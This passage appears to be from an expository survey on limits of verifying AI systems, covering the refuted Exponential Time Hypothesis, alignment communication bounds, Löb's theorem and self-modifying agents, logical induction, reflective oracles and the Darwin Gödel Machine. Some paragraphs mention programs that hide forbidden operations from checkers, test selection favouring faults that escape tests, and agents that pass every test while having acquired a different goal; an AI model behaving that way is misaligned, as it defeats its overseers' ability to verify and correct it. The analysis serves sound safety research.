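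Some claims of hardness relied on a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3-SAT has *n* true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "*x* is true or *y* is false or *z* is true", and the task is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause. The hypothesis is that, for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(ε*n*) steps. A strong form adds that as clauses get longer, the time needed approaches that of trying all 2^*n* settings.

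Both are false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released algorithms that take 2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)) steps for clauses of any fixed length. The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so theorists write the running time as 2^o(*n*).

Only the claims that derive a precise exponential running time for a problem from one of the two hypotheses have lost support. Some are now known to be false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several problems that now have 2^o(*n*) algorithms, including Vertex Cover, which asks for a small set of points that touches every link in a network. The paper reports that no such algorithms are known for related problems in which the chosen points must also be connected.

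Many other claims survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues return to a 1990 conjecture by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt that no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length *L* in 2^(*L*^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict it. For finding a round trip through every point of a flat network, the old hypothesis ruled out algorithms that take 2^o(√*n*) steps, and the 1990 conjecture rules out those that take 2^(*n*^(0.5−ε)). The difference would matter little to anyone hoping to verify a large system, but the weaker limit also rests on a conjecture.

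NP-completeness results are unaffected because they depend at most on the assumption that P and NP differ. Gumbau Mezquita's proof that verification is PSPACE-hard is also unaffected. The time hierarchy theorem and the results of Panigrahy and Sharan depend on no unproven assumptions.

The refutation also has little practical effect so far. The new exponent is *n* times a constant times log log *n* / √log *n*, and this last factor shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when *n* is 65,536 and falls to one half only when *n* reaches 2^256. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculates that for formulas with one clause per variable, the proved bound for Anthropic's method beats the best older algorithms only from about 2^33,858 clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lower this to about 2^420, or 10^126, which still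 exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe by a wide margin. The crossover for OpenAI's algorithm is even larger. Majdoddin also proves that a broad class of methods like Anthropic's cannot gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, so better constants would not be enough to make them practical.

### The cost of agreement

Some limits on alignment come from the need to communicate, rather than from a diagonal argument or a hard search. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) models alignment as *N* agents, some human and some AI, who start with different beliefs and exchange messages until their estimates for each of *M* objectives agree to within ε, with high probability. Nayebi proves that in some cases they must exchange at least on the order of *M* × *N*² × log(1/ε) bits. This bound holds even if the agents have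 unlimited computing power, because it counts only the bits they exchange.

The bound is modest for small groups. With 100 objectives, ten agents and ε = 1/1,000, it is about 100,000 bits (less than a typical photograph), multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify. The bound becomes a serious obstacle if people try to encode a huge number of values separately, and Nayebi concludes that they should agree on a small set.

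A stronger bound applies to a narrower class of methods, in which each bit of a message can shift the odds only by a limited factor and the agents first work out a shared starting belief in a prescribed way. For these methods, the required communication also grows in proportion to *D*, the number of possible situations in a task. If describing a situation takes 300 bits, *D* can be 2^300.

Nayebi gives an example of two agents with limited computing power who already share a starting belief and need only agree on one objective to within 1/2, with probability 1/2. They might need about 10^(10^13) calls to basic operations. This figure is an upper bound for one particular method, so it does not show that agreement requires that many calls. A separate result gives a lower bound for methods that learn by random sampling. If the agents' beliefs differ only about a very rare situation, they may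 need exponentially many samples to find it. Nayebi therefore recommends testing the situations that matter most for safety instead of trying to cover all situations evenly.

### Hard cases that are also typical

Nayebi's lower bounds, like the others in this section, show that some hard case exists. Critics of complexity theory have long objected that such results may reflect a few pathological inputs. Aaronson lists this objection with three others: that the theory describes only what happens as problems grow without limit, that its main principles are unproved, and that it covers too narrow a kind of computer.

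Two of these gained support in October 2026. A widely used conjecture turned out to be false, and the algorithms that refuted it are useless at any input size that will arise in practice. Aaronson's general reply is that science always works with approximate theories, and that anyone who rejects the conclusions of the best available theory should explain why. This is reasonable, but an engineer who can show that a verifier works on the programs at hand has given that explanation.

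Aaronson's reply about typical cases is more specific. Since the 1980s, theorists have also studied how hard problems are on average, largely because cryptography needs problems that are hard nearly every time. They have proved that random instances of a few problems, such as the discrete logarithm problem used in some encryption, are as hard as the hardest instances. No one knows whether any NP-complete problem has this property.

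Cryptography also gives a quick way to write programs that are typically hard to check. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random string. Consider a program that takes a 256-bit seed, stretches it to 512 bits, and performs a forbidden operation if the result equals a string stored in its code. If the programmer picked the stored string at random, almost certainly no seed produces it, and the program is safe. If the programmer generated it from a seed, the program is unsafe. An efficient checker that distinguished the two kinds of program noticeably better than guessing would break the generator. So if the generator is secure, an efficient checker that never makes a mistake must abstain on nearly all of these programs. Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist, and a proof would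 also show that P and NP differ, but modern cryptography relies on the assumption that these generators exist.

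## Can an agent rely on an approximate model of itself?

An AI agent could rely on an approximate model of its own future behaviour, because the diagonal argument rules out only a self-model that is both perfect and fully general. People rely on such a model when they set an alarm for six. They have not proved that they will get up, and sometimes they do not, but the plan usually works.

Some agents may need more certainty than an approximate self-model provides. An agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor may be unable to undo a bad decision, so its designers might allow only changes it can prove safe. Löb's theorem makes that rule much harder to follow than it seems.

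### Löb's theorem

Let S be a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Checking a proof is a computation, and S can describe computations, so S can express statements about its own proofs. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that, for any statement φ, S proves "if S proves φ, then φ is true" only when S already proves φ.

For example, let φ be "0 = 1". S can refute this statement, so "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that S never proves 0 = 1, which means that S is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if S proved that claim, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent S therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

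The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose S proves "if S proves φ, then φ".

1. A diagonal construction gives a sentence ψ that is equivalent, provably in S, to "if S proves ψ, then φ".
2. If S proves ψ, it can also check that proof and so prove that it proves ψ. Together these give a proof of φ. S can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if S proves ψ, then S proves φ".
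3. Combining this with the starting assumption, S proves "if S proves ψ, then φ".
4. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so S proves ψ. It then proves that it proves ψ, and φ follows.

### Why an agent that needs proofs cannot approve its successor

Suppose agent A takes an action only if it can prove in S that the action is safe. A is considering building agent B, which follows the same rule and also uses S, but searches for proofs faster. A must first prove in S that everything B does will be safe.

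A can read B's code and prove that B acts only when S proves the action safe. A must also show that if S proves an action safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, S proves this for a particular action only if it already proves that the action is safe. The Löbian obstacle is that A would therefore have to prove each of B's possible actions safe in advance, even though B was built to find actions A had not considered.

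It applies even if B is an exact copy of A. Read strictly, the rule would not even let A approve leaving itself switched on. A weaker rule, that a change must not make things worse, avoids part of the problem. A can replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one by proving that both give the same output, without trusting S's other proofs. But this approach doesn't help A approve a successor that will choose different actions.

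Another partial solution is to give A a stronger system: S plus an axiom that whatever S proves is true. A can then approve a successor that uses S, but that successor can approve only agents with a still weaker system. A designer who wants a thousand generations therefore has to start with a thousand layers of such axioms.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, included the obstacle in its research agenda. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that people may create a superintelligent system indirectly, by building a less capable one that improves itself or designs its successors. The final system would then be only as reliable as the first one's reasoning about those changes. Engineers already use formal logic for software that must not fail,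 such as autopilots, and an agent might need something similar for its riskiest decisions. MIRI also favoured problems that few others were studying and that nobody could safely leave to later AI systems.

Soares and Fallenstein accept that practical agents will have to reason with probabilities, but they say many of the same obstacles had already appeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability.

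### Will real agents meet the obstacle?

Critics of this research point out that people predict their own behaviour without proofs, and see no reason why an AI would need them. They also note that program analysis produces useful proofs despite Rice's theorem, by abstaining on some programs or by accepting only those that are easy to check. An agent could propose only successors that are easy to check, or require every change to come with a proof of safety.

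The comparison with program analysis fails because the Löbian obstacle arises even when the agent has to judge only one successor, rather than all programs, and knows that successor's code completely. Requiring a proof with every change doesn't avoid the obstacle, because that requirement is what causes it. An engineer who considers the requirement safe is assuming that whatever S proves is true. That assumption may be correct, but an agent that can use only S can't prove it.

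The comparison with people is more persuasive. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, develops it in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on Arbital. An agent has to estimate how much good a successor will do, just as it estimates other facts about the world. If it estimates as well as people do and shares our values, it will not systematically overrate or underrate its successors. People trust themselves as far as their record justifies, without an axiom that their own beliefs are true. They can treat their own judgment as strong evidence, which new information may outweigh.

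This makes the obstacle much less threatening, but the argument shows only that an agent with good values and good estimates needs no special theory of self-trust. It doesn't show that developers can tell whether they have built such an agent.

In 2016, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess MIRI's papers. One doubted that the problem would matter, because real agents will mostly use heuristics and will turn to logic only when it helps. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replies that if heuristics approximate something that would not work, they probably won't work well either, and that diagonal arguments aren't limited to systems based on logic.

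That reply is right about a heuristic that tries to imitate a perfect predictor of everything, but an agent's heuristics could approximate a different method that works. Soares agreed with another reviewer that sound reasoning with probabilities would probably avoid the problem, as people seem to. The remaining dispute was over how hard it would be to make an AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons.

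Critics also doubt that such an understanding would help, since they know of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. Soares and Fallenstein had offered an analogy with chess. Nobody can build the full tree of possible games, but without the idea of a tree it would be hard to justify confidence in a chess program's shortcuts. The analogy gives a reason to look for a theory of self-reference, but little evidence that engineers will need one.

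### Probabilities instead of proofs

MIRI researchers soon found the kind of workable ideal that Soares had called for in his reply. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it daily. Each probability is treated as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy and limited losses can make unlimited profits.

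If the statement "on day *n*, the price of this statement will be below 50 cents" is priced at 40 cents that day, it is true and a share is worth $1, so traders should buy. If the price is 60 cents, the statement is false and they should sell. With a new statement of this kind for each day, the price approaches 50 cents as *n* grows, and ends up so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of 50 cents it will fall on.

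A reasoner of this kind also learns to trust itself. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 80%, it gives the statement about 80% or more now. It also learns to trust its proof system, up to any proof length a program can specify. By day *n*, for large *n*, it is nearly certain that no proof shorter than, say, 2^*n* symbols leads to a contradiction. But it never becomes certain that the system is consistent for proofs of every length, so it lacks the complete self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for proof-based agents.

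The algorithm needs an enormous amount of computation. Each day it simulates a growing collection of traders and searches through possible prices until it finds some at which they can gain almost nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. They also prove that no computable formula gives the time the algorithm will take to become confident of a provable statement. With such a formula, we could recognise an unprovable statement because its price would still be too low after that time. We could then decide which statements have proofs, which no algorithm can do.

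Reflective oracles deal with self-reference by answering some questions at random. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes one that answers questions such as "will machine M output 1 with a probability above one half?", even if M consults the same oracle. If the probability is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random.

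Suppose M queries the oracle with this question about itself and then does the opposite, outputting 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no". If the oracle answered "yes" 70% of the time, M would output 1 only 30% of the time, so the correct answer would always be "no". The oracle is consistent only if it answers "yes" half the time. M then outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

Reflective oracles also let agents reason about each other. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs can't both predict each other perfectly, because whichever expects to lose would switch. If both use a reflective oracle, each plays heads half the time, which is the game's only equilibrium.

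The oracle gives up predicting the individual outcome in exactly the cases that a diagonal argument exploits. It also promises nothing about machines that might run forever, so it doesn't solve the halting problem. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such oracles exist, but no ordinary program can act as one for all machines. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) notes that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. The program can't generally tell when they have settled.

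A limited version of the oracle is computable. Suppose it must answer *n* questions about machines, and each machine consults the oracle at most *B* times, using only questions from the same list. Fallenstein and colleagues turn this into a game with *n*(2*B* + 1) players, in which any equilibrium gives suitable answers. For example, ten questions with up to three consultations per machine need a game with 70 players.

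### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

Real agents can search only for proofs up to some length. In principle, this limit removes the Löbian obstacle for any single statement φ. A system can prove "if φ has a proof of at most a million characters, then φ" by checking every text up to that length. Either one of them proves φ, or none does and the claim is trivially true. But there are far too many texts to check, and the agent needs a general reason to trust its proofs.

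Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves that a system still has difficulty trusting its own proofs in general when their length is limited. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*, and suppose a system proves that, for every *k*, if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. The system then also proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. This requires *f*(*k*) to grow fast enough with *k*, but in an efficient proof system any rate faster than the logarithm of *k* is enough.

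The same theorem can help agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Critch considers a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that the opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. This follows from the bounded theorem, because their code directly implies that if there is a short enough proof that they cooperate, then they cooperate. One might expect both searches to fail, since each program's cooperation depends on the other's, and dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whom Critch asked got the outcome wrong at first.

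This result still relies on proof, whereas logical induction and reflective oracles replace it with an approximation. Limiting proof length makes the agents computable, but it does not give them general trust in their own proofs. The time needed to search every text of up to *k* characters also grows exponentially with *k*, so a practical FairBot would need a more efficient search or a proof supplied by someone else.

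### Testing changes instead of proving them safe

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after it proves that the rewrite is beneficial. Systems built on language models cannot produce such proofs. Even another tool may help or hurt a coding agent, depending on how its model was trained. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a test.

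Their system began with one coding agent, which ran on a fixed language model and had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, an existing agent studied the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposed an improvement and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the new agent and kept it if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent, since a poor version might lead to a better one later. Agents were more likely to become parents if they had higher scores or fewer working offspring.

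The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system also did better than a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so the improved agents seem to have become better at making improvements.

This supports Christiano's view that self-trust can rest on a track record. The agents did not need to prove anything about their successors, or even to predict them accurately, because a bad prediction led only to a failed test. However, the agents changed only the code around the language model, not the model itself, and they could not alter the procedure for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

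An agent's high score may also be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which addresses this by judging agents on the performance of their whole lineage. This gives a more useful estimate of long-term progress, but only on the abilities the tests cover.

### Do errors build up?

The strongest reason to want proofs is that small risks add up. A defender of MIRI's approach could imagine a careful person who runs as a computer program and makes billions of small changes to their own mind. Ordinary judgment might be right about nearly all of the changes, but the few mistakes could alter the person's values. If the person noticed this danger, they might refuse to make most of the changes.

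The more changes an agent makes, the less risk it can accept from each one. If the risks are independent, an agent that wants a 99% chance of getting through ten changes unharmed can accept a risk of about one in 1,000 for each. For a billion changes, the acceptable risk is about one in 100 billion. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. For one in 100 billion, the tester needs about 300 billion such trials and would have to repeat them for every change.

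Christiano argues in his Arbital essay that "tens" of improvements is more realistic than "billions". Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as productive, by which time it can redo the earlier work. Developers can group small changes into a few large updates and test each one thoroughly, with the previous version monitoring the new one. The most dangerous mistakes would also be unusual, because they would have to change what the system is trying to do while barely changing its behaviour.

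Grouping changes into larger updates reduces the number of decisions, but mistakes are easier to miss in a large update. Monitoring by the previous version helps only if that version can recognise the problem, and closely related systems may miss the same problems. Selecting agents for high scores also favours any fault that raises the score and escapes the tests, as it does with other programs.

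The Darwin Gödel Machine's results can't show whether an agent's values would survive many rounds of self-modification, because its benchmarks measure coding ability. An agent that wrote better code but had acquired a different goal could pass every test. A proof could rule that out only if someone had first formally specified the goal and what would count as keeping it.
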